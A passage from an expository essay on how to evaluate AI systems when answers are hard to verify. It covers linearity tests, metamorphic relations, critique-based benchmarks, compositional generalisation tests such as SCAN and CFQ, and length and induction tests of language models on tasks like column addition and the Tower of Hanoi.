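The guarantee extends to somewhat higher failure rates but breaks down abruptly at 2/9. Rubinfeld and Shin (2006), in *Lecture 3*, cite a theorem by Don Coppersmith that covers any failure rate below 2/9. *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025) describes functions that fail exactly 2/9 of the time, yet no linear function matches them on more than a tiny share of inputs. One such function divides a number by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number. The rounded results usually add up. For example, 3 and 4 each give 1, and their sum, 7, gives 2. The results fail to add up only when both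 are rounded up or both are rounded down. For example, 4 and 4 each give 1, but their sum, 8, gives 3.

### Why doubling passes

A program can pass every linearity check and still compute the wrong function, for example by returning the remainder of 2x instead of x, or by always returning 0. Warmbrand describes a second check for this, f(z + 1) = f(z) + 1, again counting 7 as 0. The doubling program always fails it because its answer goes up by 2 instead of 1.

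The second check would not be enough by itself. Suppose a program is right for the lower half of the range and 3 too high for the upper half. Its answers go up by 1 at every step except the two where the halves meet, so the second check would almost never catch it. But the program fails the linearity check five times in eight, because that check compares numbers from distant parts of the range.

According to Warmbrand, multiplying whole numbers needs no second check. The inputs still wrap around at 2^n, but the products do not, so the tester has to add a correction of y × 2^n whenever x₁ + x₂ wraps around. This correction is the right size only if the program really multiplies by y, so a program that doubled every product would fail about half the checks.

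### Recovering the right answer

The evaluator can also use the linearity equation to correct wrong answers. To find the right value at x, the evaluator draws a random r and calculates f(x + r) − f(r). Although x is fixed, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with eleven random values of r and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to less than one in ten million.

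Self-correction is useful to people whose questions differ from the evaluator's. Suppose the program gets the remainder wrong for every number ending in 00. Random testing would show an error rate of only 1%, but someone who works with round numbers might get only wrong answers. Self-correction gives this user the right answer nearly every time, because it replaces each round number with two random ones.

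Checking answers against each other requires that the program's answer to one question not depend on which others the evaluator asks. It also requires a way to turn any question into random ones whose answers combine to give the answer to the original. Warmbrand shows how to do this for multiplication, by splitting each factor into two random parts and adding the four products. Nobody has an equivalent for medicine or law. In medicine, for example, you can't diagnose one patient by combining the diagnoses of random others.

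### Whole numbers of any size

The theorem relies on a finite group, but there are infinitely many whole numbers. An evaluator can't draw from all of them with equal probability, and if they draw from a limited range, some sums will fall outside that range.

In *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, Kiwi, Magniez and Santha prove a version for limited ranges. The evaluator draws x and y from −4n to 4n, so their sums range from −8n to 8n, but the conclusion covers only numbers from −n to n. If the equation must hold exactly and fails with probability p, where p is at most 1/384, the program differs from a linear function on at most a fraction 64p of the smaller range. Bringing that bound down to 1% takes about 19,200 checks without a failure. A program that starts returning 5 for every number above 8n would still pass.

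*Derandomized Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing in Low Soundness Regime* (2024) mentions tests for amenable groups, which include the integers. These groups allow a kind of average over all their members that stays the same when you shift every member by a fixed amount. But for the integers, such an average gives every finite range a weight of zero, so nobody can use it to draw test questions.

### Metamorphic relations

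Software testers use the same idea with relations that don't come with a theorem. A *metamorphic relation* is a known relation between the right answers to two questions, and you can use it without knowing either answer. In addition, swapping the two numbers should leave the total unchanged, and so should moving 2 from one number to the other. Writing a zero at the end of both numbers should multiply the total by ten.

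Starting from 368 + 235, these changes give 235 + 368, 370 + 233 and 3680 + 2350. They catch different mistakes:

| Faulty rule | Swap the numbers | Move 2 across | Add a zero to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carries | passes | caught | passes |
| Looks only one column back for a carry | passes | caught | passes |
| Adds 1 to every total | passes | passes | caught |
| Doubles every total | passes | passes | passes |

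Swapping the numbers catches none of the four mistakes, because each mistake treats both numbers alike. A system that doubles every answer satisfies all three relations, just as it passed the linearity test. A single known answer, such as 1 + 0 = 1, would expose it. Even a few reliable answers are therefore very useful, because they can rule out systems that are wrong in a consistent way.

Outside mathematics, the relations are less certain. If you replace "Paris" with "Rome" in a sentence, only the city's name should change in the translation. Replacing "Anna" with "Peter" can correctly change other words too, because many languages mark gender on adjectives or verbs. In diagnosis, the order in which a doctor lists the symptoms shouldn't matter, but adding a symptom can make a disease more or less likely. A contradiction proves an error only if the relation holds, and someone who knows the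 subject has to check that it does.

In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) used metamorphic relations to test whether models had merely memorised exam answers. They gave 60 models 1,171 questions from 30 sample exams, available online, for professional software testers. Only two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reached the 65% pass mark in every exam. Ul Haq and Cabot then took questions that each of these two had answered correctly and altered them in six ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding irrelevant sentences or reordering the options.

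GPT-5 answered 93.6% of its 515 altered questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash 91.5%. Ul Haq and Cabot had selected only questions the models got right, so the score before the changes was necessarily 100%. They describe the lower scores as a drop in performance, but GPT-5's answers varied between runs of the original exams, so it might have missed some of these questions even without the changes. Asking the original questions again would have shown how much of the drop came from the alterations.

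GPT-5 did worst when Ul Haq and Cabot replaced all the options with irrelevant ones and added "none of the above". This change accounted for 12 of its 33 errors. The 515 questions were spread over six kinds of change, so GPT-5 got roughly 14% of the questions of this kind wrong, compared with 3% to 6% for each of the other kinds. Gemini 3 Flash made eight errors on questions of this kind, but it made just as many when the only change was to use synonyms.

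Consistency checks are most useful where no answer key exists. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied them to chess, forecasting and law. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecast sports records that sometimes got worse over time. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Each contradiction proves that the system made a mistake, but not that it is bad at the task overall, since a chess engine can occasionally give inconsistent evaluations and still beat every human player.

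### Critique-resilient correctness

A contradiction can also appear within a single answer. Suppose a system says that 368 + 235 = 503. In the tens column, 6 + 3 makes 9 but the total has a 0, so the units must have carried a 1. The tens then add up to 10, which carries a 1 into the hundreds, but the 5 in the total is 3 + 2 without a carry. Every wrong total contains a fault like this, either in one column or between two neighbouring columns. In a very long sum, a critic may have to search a thousand columns to find the fault, but anyone can then confirm it by checking one or two.

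*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference between finding a fault and confirming one in a test meant to compare models on problems too hard for people to write or mark reliably. An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic points out a specific fault that a verifier confirms within a fixed limit on effort. A fault can be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.

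In this test, one model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models try to find fault with them. One confirmed fault eliminates the question. If no fault is confirmed, another model answers the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts the answer or criticises it. The two can debate the criticism before the remaining models judge it. People decide only when the judges disagree.

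Marro and colleagues ran this test with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Of 2,464 question-model pairings, 1,897 remained after the first stage, and the answering model won about 65% of them. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. This is encouraging, but the eight models differed so much in ability that almost any sensible test would have ranked them roughly correctly.

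Marro and colleagues also report that the rankings hardly changed when weak models, even GPT-3.5, replaced people as the final judges. They conclude that a weak judge can supervise a contest between stronger models. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because replacing the people could affect only a small share of the results. The automated judges had already unanimously upheld 566 criticisms of answers and rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide. A harder test would include many plausible but mistaken criticisms.

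If a verifier never confirms a false report of an error, any error it confirms shows that the answer is wrong. An answer with no confirmed errors may still be wrong, because its critics may have been too weak to find the error. A critic can prove a sum correct by checking every column and finding no errors, but most mathematical arguments have no complete list of places to check.

To estimate how many wrong answers survived, Marro and colleagues compared surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve.

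Strong models might also agree because they share a misconception, which would make their wrong answers compatible and cause a critic with the same misconception to miss the error. GPT-5.4 also marked the answers directly and judged up to 99% of a model's answers correct, which suggests that shared mistakes were rare among the best models. But GPT-5.4 might make some of the same mistakes. For problems that can be stated formally, a proof checker offers evidence that doesn't depend on another model's judgment, if the formal statement matches the original question.

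## Compositional tests: known parts in new combinations

People understand most sentences without having met them before, because they know the words and how words fit together. A language is *compositional* if the meaning of every expression depends only on its parts and the way they combine. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, give examples of the rules that a simple command language might follow:

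translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)
translate(x and y) = translate(x) translate(y)

"Walk twice" therefore means walk, walk. Since x and y can be commands of any length, these two rules cover infinitely many commands. Someone who knows the rules and learns a new verb, "jump", can immediately follow "jump twice and walk". An evaluator who knew that a system followed such rules would only need to check that it had each rule and word right.

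Evaluators usually can't assume this, because a system might have learned "walk twice" and "run twice" as separate phrases. They therefore test it on new combinations of parts from its training data.

### Words that mean the same everywhere

Knowing the parts is not enough if a part can mean different things in different combinations. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved how much this matters for a system trying to work out what expressions in a programming language mean just from reading code. Code often contains assertions, which check that two expressions have the same value, so they imagined a learner that can ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context.

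A language is *strongly transparent* if every expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent because 2 + 6 always equals 8. Python is not, because x can stand for 2 in one program and 3 in another.

In a strongly transparent language, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, checking whether each has the same value as a given expression. It stops at the first match, which it must eventually find because every expression matches itself. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they have the same first match, so the learner can use queries about only one context to tell whether they are equal in every context.

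This takes finitely many queries for each expression but infinitely many for the whole language. Transparency means the learner doesn't have to check every context. To avoid checking every expression too, it would need rules for working out the value of a whole from its parts, which Merrill and colleagues don't assume.

Without transparency, the learner can fail on even a single expression. In their example, each program contains a number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M, a constant that the learner doesn't know and that may be infinite. Suppose the function has returned True every time and the largest n so far was 1,000. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, so the learner can't tell whether the function always returns True. The hidden constant plays the same role as the threshold in quus. If n can't exceed a million, though, the learner can find any threshold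 in that range with about twenty queries, using the halving method that locates θ in Agarwal's example.

The theorem is about learning, but an evaluator is in much the same position as the learner. Suppose a system handles "twice" correctly except in commands longer than some unknown length. No finite set of questions can rule this out unless the evaluator has reason to think the system treats "twice" the same way in every command, or knows the greatest length that matters.

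Context can matter without making a domain impossible to test. In column addition, each column's result depends only on its two digits and the incoming carry, so there are just 200 cases. In medicine, nobody can reduce the context to a single digit like the carry. Two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a system that knows what each drug does may still not know that they interact.

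### Choosing which combinations to hold out

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers and colleagues (2019) call the parts *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. They argue that a good test keeps each atom equally common in training and testing while making the compounds as different as possible. For example, a model could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?"

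If a part is missing from a model's training, failing a test that uses it is only weak evidence that the model cannot combine parts it knows. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising basic skills helped models only weakly with harder tasks that also required skills they had not practised.

An evaluator can measure the difference with a small command language. It has four verbs (walk, look, run, jump), four modifiers (left, right, twice, thrice) and the word "and". The verbs and modifiers form 16 verb–modifier pairs, and joining any two pairs with "and" gives 256 commands. The evaluator holds out the pairs "walk left", "look right", "run twice" and "jump thrice". Every verb and modifier still appears in three of the other twelve pairs.

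The system trains on commands made only from those twelve pairs, apart from a few that the evaluator keeps for comparison. The test commands then fall into three groups:

| Pairs in the command | Possible commands | Example | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 144 | walk right and run left | about 0 |
| One familiar, one new | 96 | walk right and jump thrice | 0.46 |
| Both new | 16 | run twice and jump thrice | 1 |

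The divergence between the training and test sets is

1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

where p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum covers all items. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds, because whether a compound appears in training matters more than how often. In the middle group, each of the twelve familiar pairs has a share of 1/12 in training and 1/24 in testing, so the divergence is 1 − 12 × (1/12)^0.1 × (1/24)^0.9, or 0.46. The atom divergence is about 0 in all three groups. If a system does well on the first group and badly on the last, it has probably learned the pairs without learning how to make new ones.

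Keysers and colleagues applied this on a much larger scale to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, many of them about films, that a model has to translate into database queries. They generated the questions from 443 rules, which they treated as the atoms. Three types of network scored 97% to 99% on a random split, but 15% to 19% on splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. Across splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy far better than differences in length did. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extended the method to questions that no program had generated, by swapping examples between the training and test sets while keeping every atom in training.

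You could build a similar test for addition by removing from the training data every sum in which a carry enters a column whose digits add up to 9. The system would still see every pair of digits and plenty of carries. Random sums often contain the missing combination, so ordinary training would have covered it. The shortcut described earlier, which looks only one column back for a carry, fits all the remaining training sums but fails on 368 + 235. A system that gets such sums right has gone beyond what its training examples required. A failure is harder to interpret, because the training data gave the system no reason to prefer the correct rule to the shortcut.

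### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to meta-learning

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property of thought *systematicity* and argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they lacked it. *Explainability Through Systematicity* explains that Fodor also took systematicity as evidence that thought has a language-like structure.

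Lake and Baroni tested the argument with an experiment called SCAN. A network has to translate commands such as "jump opposite left" into a sequence of actions, in this case two left turns and a jump. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were standard before transformers, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best one got 99.8% of the rest right.

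They then trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, along with every command that used the other verbs. The best network got 1.2% of the longer commands with "jump" right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best score was 90.3%, apparently because the networks had already learned from commands such as "walk left" how a left turn fits into a sequence.

Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who could follow the longer command could almost certainly follow the shorter one, so a score of 90% here doesn't mean that the network had learned the rule and made occasional errors in applying it.

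Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the networks had little evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training data. The score on the remaining commands rose to 38% with eight added commands, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. A system that had found the general rule should have needed very few examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) made the opposite objection, that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

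Later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 tasks that gave it practice at combining words. Each task had a new set of rules, so the network had to work out what the words meant from a few examples and then follow new instructions. The study also gave 25 people 14 examples of a made-up language in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. They got 80.7% of the new instructions right, and the network got 82.4%.

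Lake and Baroni trained the network on human-like mistakes, at about the rate people made them, so the close match is less surprising. It is more impressive that the best version got everything right when it always gave its most likely answer. A similar method cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%, but it failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer action sequences and on more complex sentence structures in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks.

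Large language models can acquire some of this ability without special training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that models trained on ordinary text also combine examples in a prompt in a human-like way. But *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that open models typically had trouble combining skills demonstrated in a prompt, partly because they failed to identify the task as a combination of those skills.

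### Newer tests with images and puzzles

To know exactly which combinations a model was trained on, researchers usually have to train it themselves. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators on simple pictures that combined four shapes with eight colours, giving 32 combinations. After training on 11 of them, the generators drew the right shape 93% of the time and the right colour 95% of the time when asked for the other 21. After training on three quarters of the combinations, they got both right every time.

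Other pairs of features were harder. When the generators had to both place and rotate an object, the rotation was right only 6% of the time after training on a quarter of the combinations, but always right after training on three quarters. The generators did badly throughout at combining shapes with numbers of objects, mostly because they drew objects that touched, which the scoring program counted as one. Success with colour and shape is therefore weak evidence about position and rotation, even in the same type of model.

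For most pairs of features, more combinations helped, while more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently help. With a fixed number of pictures, accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape rose from about 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average to 100% when it had appeared in six or more. As with "jump" in SCAN, the models seem to have gradually learned to combine features by seeing many combinations.

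In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) studied parts that interfere with one another. They trained transformers on 30 million puzzles that require turning one grid of digits into another, using moves such as shifting a row or rotating a small block. The largest model solved 79.6% of new puzzles of the same kind, but only 55.3% of a set that included combinations of moves whose effects partly cancel out.

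The model solved 15.8% of the puzzles in the hardest third of that set, but their reference solutions took 9 to 12 moves, and the training examples had at most 9. Length can't explain its 54% on the middle third, where reference solutions took 5 to 8 moves. When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions between moves, the model did about as well as on the ordinary test. It also did about that well when they gave it every move but the last, so part of the difficulty was finding the moves.

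Tests of commercial models have to be looser. Each prompt combines many requirements, but nobody has held any combination out of training. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for image generators. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of visual elements from three to ten, according to *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports that the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 79% on individual requirements but only 34% on whole prompts. A program that checked each requirement and edited or redrew the image raised the whole-prompt score to 71%.

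If the generator met each requirement independently with a probability of 79%, it would satisfy all five requirements of a prompt only 31% of the time, so the gap between 79% and 34% doesn't show that it has a special problem with combinations. To show that, the error rate on combinations has to be higher than the errors on single parts would produce.

Newer image models score about 90% on the original GenEval, but they still struggle when a prompt sets strict constraints. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested models on prompts for images such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, fully satisfied 24% of the prompts, while GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the images, satisfied 40%. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for another generator, GPT-Image-2.5, its score rose from 15% to 33%. Many of GPT-Image-2.5's failures therefore came from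 working out what to draw.

### Was the combination new?

Models trained on much of the web may have seen almost any natural combination. Sethi and colleagues point out that the scores of such models can't show whether they generalised or retrieved familiar patterns. An evaluator without the training data can't search it for the test questions, and contamination can be hard to detect even with the data.

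A question chosen at random from a huge number of combinations is very likely to be new as a whole, but its larger pieces may still be familiar. For example, Lake and Baroni trained one network on 2% of the SCAN commands, and it got 54% of the rest right. But the test commands were built from shorter ones without "and" or "after", used alone or as halves of a longer command. Every one of these had also appeared in training, eight times on average, so the network only had to join familiar halves.

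Researchers who control the training can hold out smaller pieces, such as single facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a set of 40,000 invented facts, 20 about each of 2,000 people or things. The model learns every fact separately. It also trains on two-step questions, such as where someone's wife was born, but 2,000 of the facts never appear in these. New two-step questions that use those 2,000 facts then test whether the model can combine them.

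To test a model that has already been trained, an evaluator can invent words and define them in the prompt, as in the experiment with "dax" and "fep". If the meanings are assigned at random, the model can't have seen them before. But a model that combines the invented words correctly has shown only that it can use definitions it has just read. It might still combine familiar medical terms wrongly, because it relies on associations from training for those.

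### Deeper nesting

A system that succeeds with pairs may still fail when combinations contain further combinations. SCAN can test this only to a limited depth because its grammar lacks recursion, which would let a rule apply repeatedly to its own result. Arithmetic allows recursion, since brackets can be nested inside brackets without limit.

Models get worse as nesting deepens. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems with one to four nested operations, 300 at each depth. Accuracy fell steadily with depth, and GPT-5.5 held up better than most but also declined. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions that required chains of logical steps. Most declined sharply after ten steps. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to 12 and collapsed between 14 and 16, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to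 16 and declined at 20 to 22. Newer models may go further, but a test that stopped at ten steps would have shown little difference between these two.

The decline isn't always steep. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a model trained on questions that required linking two facts. It scored 90.7% on questions requiring three facts and 88.0% on questions requiring five. If each fact had carried the same risk of error, the score for five would have been about 85%. This is good evidence that the model learned a way of linking facts that works beyond pairs, but the questions required at most three more facts than those in its training.

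*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) notes that a problem's depth depends on the level at which you describe it. For example, 368 + 235 can be described as one addition, three column additions, or a longer series of steps within the columns. A system that handles three nested additions of single-digit numbers may fail on three nested additions of hundred-digit numbers, so a certificate for a given depth must specify what counts as one step and how large that step can be.

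## Inductive tests: from cases of one size to the next

Any set of test questions has a longest and a most deeply nested question, so larger cases always remain untested. Mathematicians handle this problem by induction: they prove a claim for the smallest case, then prove that if it holds for one size, it also holds for the next. Together the two proofs cover every size, because repeating the step leads from the smallest case to any other. An evaluator can try to do the same by testing the smallest case and the step, instead of testing one size after another.

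### Two hundred cases

In column addition, the step is a single column. It has only 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so an evaluator can check them all against one equation:

first digit + second digit + carry in = digit written + 10 × carry out

To see why this is enough, suppose someone has finished k columns. Let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two original numbers, W the number written so far, and c the current carry. The claim is that

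A + B = W + c × 10^k

Before the first column, all four are 0, so the claim holds. In 368 + 235, after two columns, the claim is that 68 + 35 = 3 + 100. The next column adds two digits to the left-hand side, each multiplied by 10^k. On the right-hand side, the step replaces the old carry with a new digit and a new carry, which together are worth as much as the old carry plus those two digits. Both sides grow by the same amount, so the claim still holds after k + 1 columns. After the last column, writing the final carry in front gives the correct total.

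If a system writes down its carries, a single sum can test all 200 cases. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry when none comes in, and 45 produce no carry when one comes in. Because these numbers match, a tester can arrange 200 columns so that every combination of digits and carry comes up exactly once. The W-method needed 199 sums because the tester can't see the carry in that method.

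### Whether every column gets the same rule

The 200 checks cover numbers of any length only if the system applies the same rule in every column and uses nothing except the two digits and the carry. You can see this in an ordinary program by reading the code, since the loop contains one copy of the rule and doesn't use the column's position.

A transformer reads the whole sum at once. To produce one digit of the total, it has to find the two matching digits among all the others and determine whether the columns to their right produce a carry. This calculation can depend on where the digits are and how many there are, so position is effectively an extra input to the step, and it has no largest value. An evaluator could test all 200 cases in each of the first 15 columns, 3,000 checks in total, and still not know for certain whether the model handles the sixteenth correctly. This may be why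 the small Llama model that learned sums of up to 15 digits failed on slightly longer ones.

If a model writes out its steps, the evaluator can apply Choi's practical test by checking, on a very large problem, that one short rule leads from each state to the next. Choi divides the rule into a part that advances the calculation and a part that determines when to stop. Both need testing, because a system that always stopped after 20 columns could still get every column it wrote right. Using stored results does not in itself count against a system. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table skips some of the repeated addition but can still work out 743 × 862 on paper.

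Choi treats a language model's weights as the fixed rule, since the same weights produce every token. But the evaluator's induction requires each column's result to depend on its digits and carry in the same way in every column, and fixed weights don't guarantee this. The weights act on all the text so far, which keeps growing, so they could handle the fifth column correctly and the five-hundredth wrongly.

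A developer could guarantee this by having an ordinary program go through the columns and send the model only the two digits and the carry for each one. There would be 200 possible prompts, and the evaluator could test each one repeatedly. The certificate would cover numbers of any length, but it would apply to the program and the model together. Most of the knowledge of addition would be in the program, and a table of 200 answers could replace the model.

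### Wrong rules and occasional slips

A system can also have the right rule and sometimes slip. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the system never corrects a mistake, n steps all go right with probability p^n. With 99.9% accuracy per step, this is the 37% chance of getting through 1,000 columns calculated earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s:

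H = ln s / ln p

A system with 99.9% per-step accuracy has an even chance of completing about 693 steps without an error, compared with about 6,931 steps at 99.99%. The two systems would score almost the same on a short test.

A system can therefore fail nearly every long sum and still know the rule. Repeating the same sum helps distinguish random slips from ignorance of the rule, because slips turn up in different columns each time, whereas a system that never carries will keep answering 593 to 368 + 235. The evaluator can also measure p on single steps and compare p^n with the success rate on long problems. If the system does much worse than p^n, independent slips are not the only cause of its errors.

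### The dispute over growing puzzles

In 2025, researchers argued over this distinction using puzzles. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is inductive. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, then move the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves.

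In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave four such puzzles to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. When the models were given the solution method for two of the puzzles, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

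A sudden collapse in accuracy isn't enough to show this, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three other objections:

- At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.
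- In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The researchers had scored models as failing these impossible puzzles.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen acknowledges having run too few trials for firm statistics.

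The second objection is right about the impossible puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The first objection doesn't fully explain the failures. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the token limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves correctly with 10. Stopping early would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't make the early moves wrong. A constant error rate doesn't explain this pattern well either, since an error in the first 50 moves would then be equally likely in both puzzles.

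The programs are good evidence that the models could state a rule for any number of disks, although this rule is a standard textbook exercise that they could have memorised. That may be enough for a user who can run the program. Someone who needs the model to make the moves itself also needs evidence that it will follow the rule to the end.

### Long runs with the method supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required almost no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.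 A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers. When they made all of those answers correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made on later turns, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

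This matters for any inductive test because it shows a step can be reliable from a clean start but unreliable in the middle of a long run. An evaluator using p^n should measure p at many points in the run, including after mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also gave reasoning models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error per 10,000 words. But a model can add a list in any order or in groups, as the researchers acknowledge, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 repeated one step 2,176 times.

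Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by building the repetition into the system. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each move was a separate task, and the model saw only the information it needed for that move. The system discarded answers with warning signs, such as incorrect formatting, and kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

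p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole run would succeed only about a third of the time. Raising k to 4 increases the chance of success to about 99%.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. With p at 40% and k = 4, the right answer would win just 16% of the time, so voting would make the system worse. A successful run is therefore good evidence that the model's earlier failures on long problems came from unreliable execution. But the run tested the step on only about a million of the roughly 3.5 billion legal arrangements of twenty disks. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that someone has already divided the task into small steps, which is much harder for a medical diagnosis than for a puzzle.

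### Which tasks transformers can extend

*Length generalisation* is a model's ability to handle inputs longer than any it was trained on. Making a model larger often doesn't produce it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nogueira and colleagues (2021) on models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters. None of the models trained to add 15-digit numbers could add 20-digit numbers, but training on 30-digit numbers could produce a model that added 60-digit ones.

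The leading theory of which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs uses a simple programming language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many symbols so far meet some condition, and compare these counts. For example, a single C-RASP program can check whether a string of any length has balanced brackets nested at most four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 throughout the string, and is 0 at the end.

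Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, given an idealised learner, transformers can learn to generalise from shorter inputs to longer ones on any task that a C-RASP program can solve. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this learner as one that fits the training data perfectly while favouring simple models. The theorem guarantees that some finite training length is enough but doesn't specify that length.

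According to Yang and colleagues, whether a task has a C-RASP program accurately predicts whether transformers extend it to longer inputs in experiments. But even when a task has such a program, models have extended it only from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, before their accuracy declined.

### How long is long enough

To find out how long the training inputs must be, researchers ask when two transformers that agree on every input up to some length must also agree on all longer ones. An evaluator can also use the answer by treating one transformer as the system under test and the other as a correct system.

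Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first such bounds for transformers, using simplified models with one or two layers. Given two such transformers and any long input, they construct a short input on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one. If the two transformers agree on all short inputs, they must therefore nearly agree on the long one. The "short" input may still have to be very long. One term in the single-layer bound grows with the sixth power of the number of different symbols, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies that term by 64.

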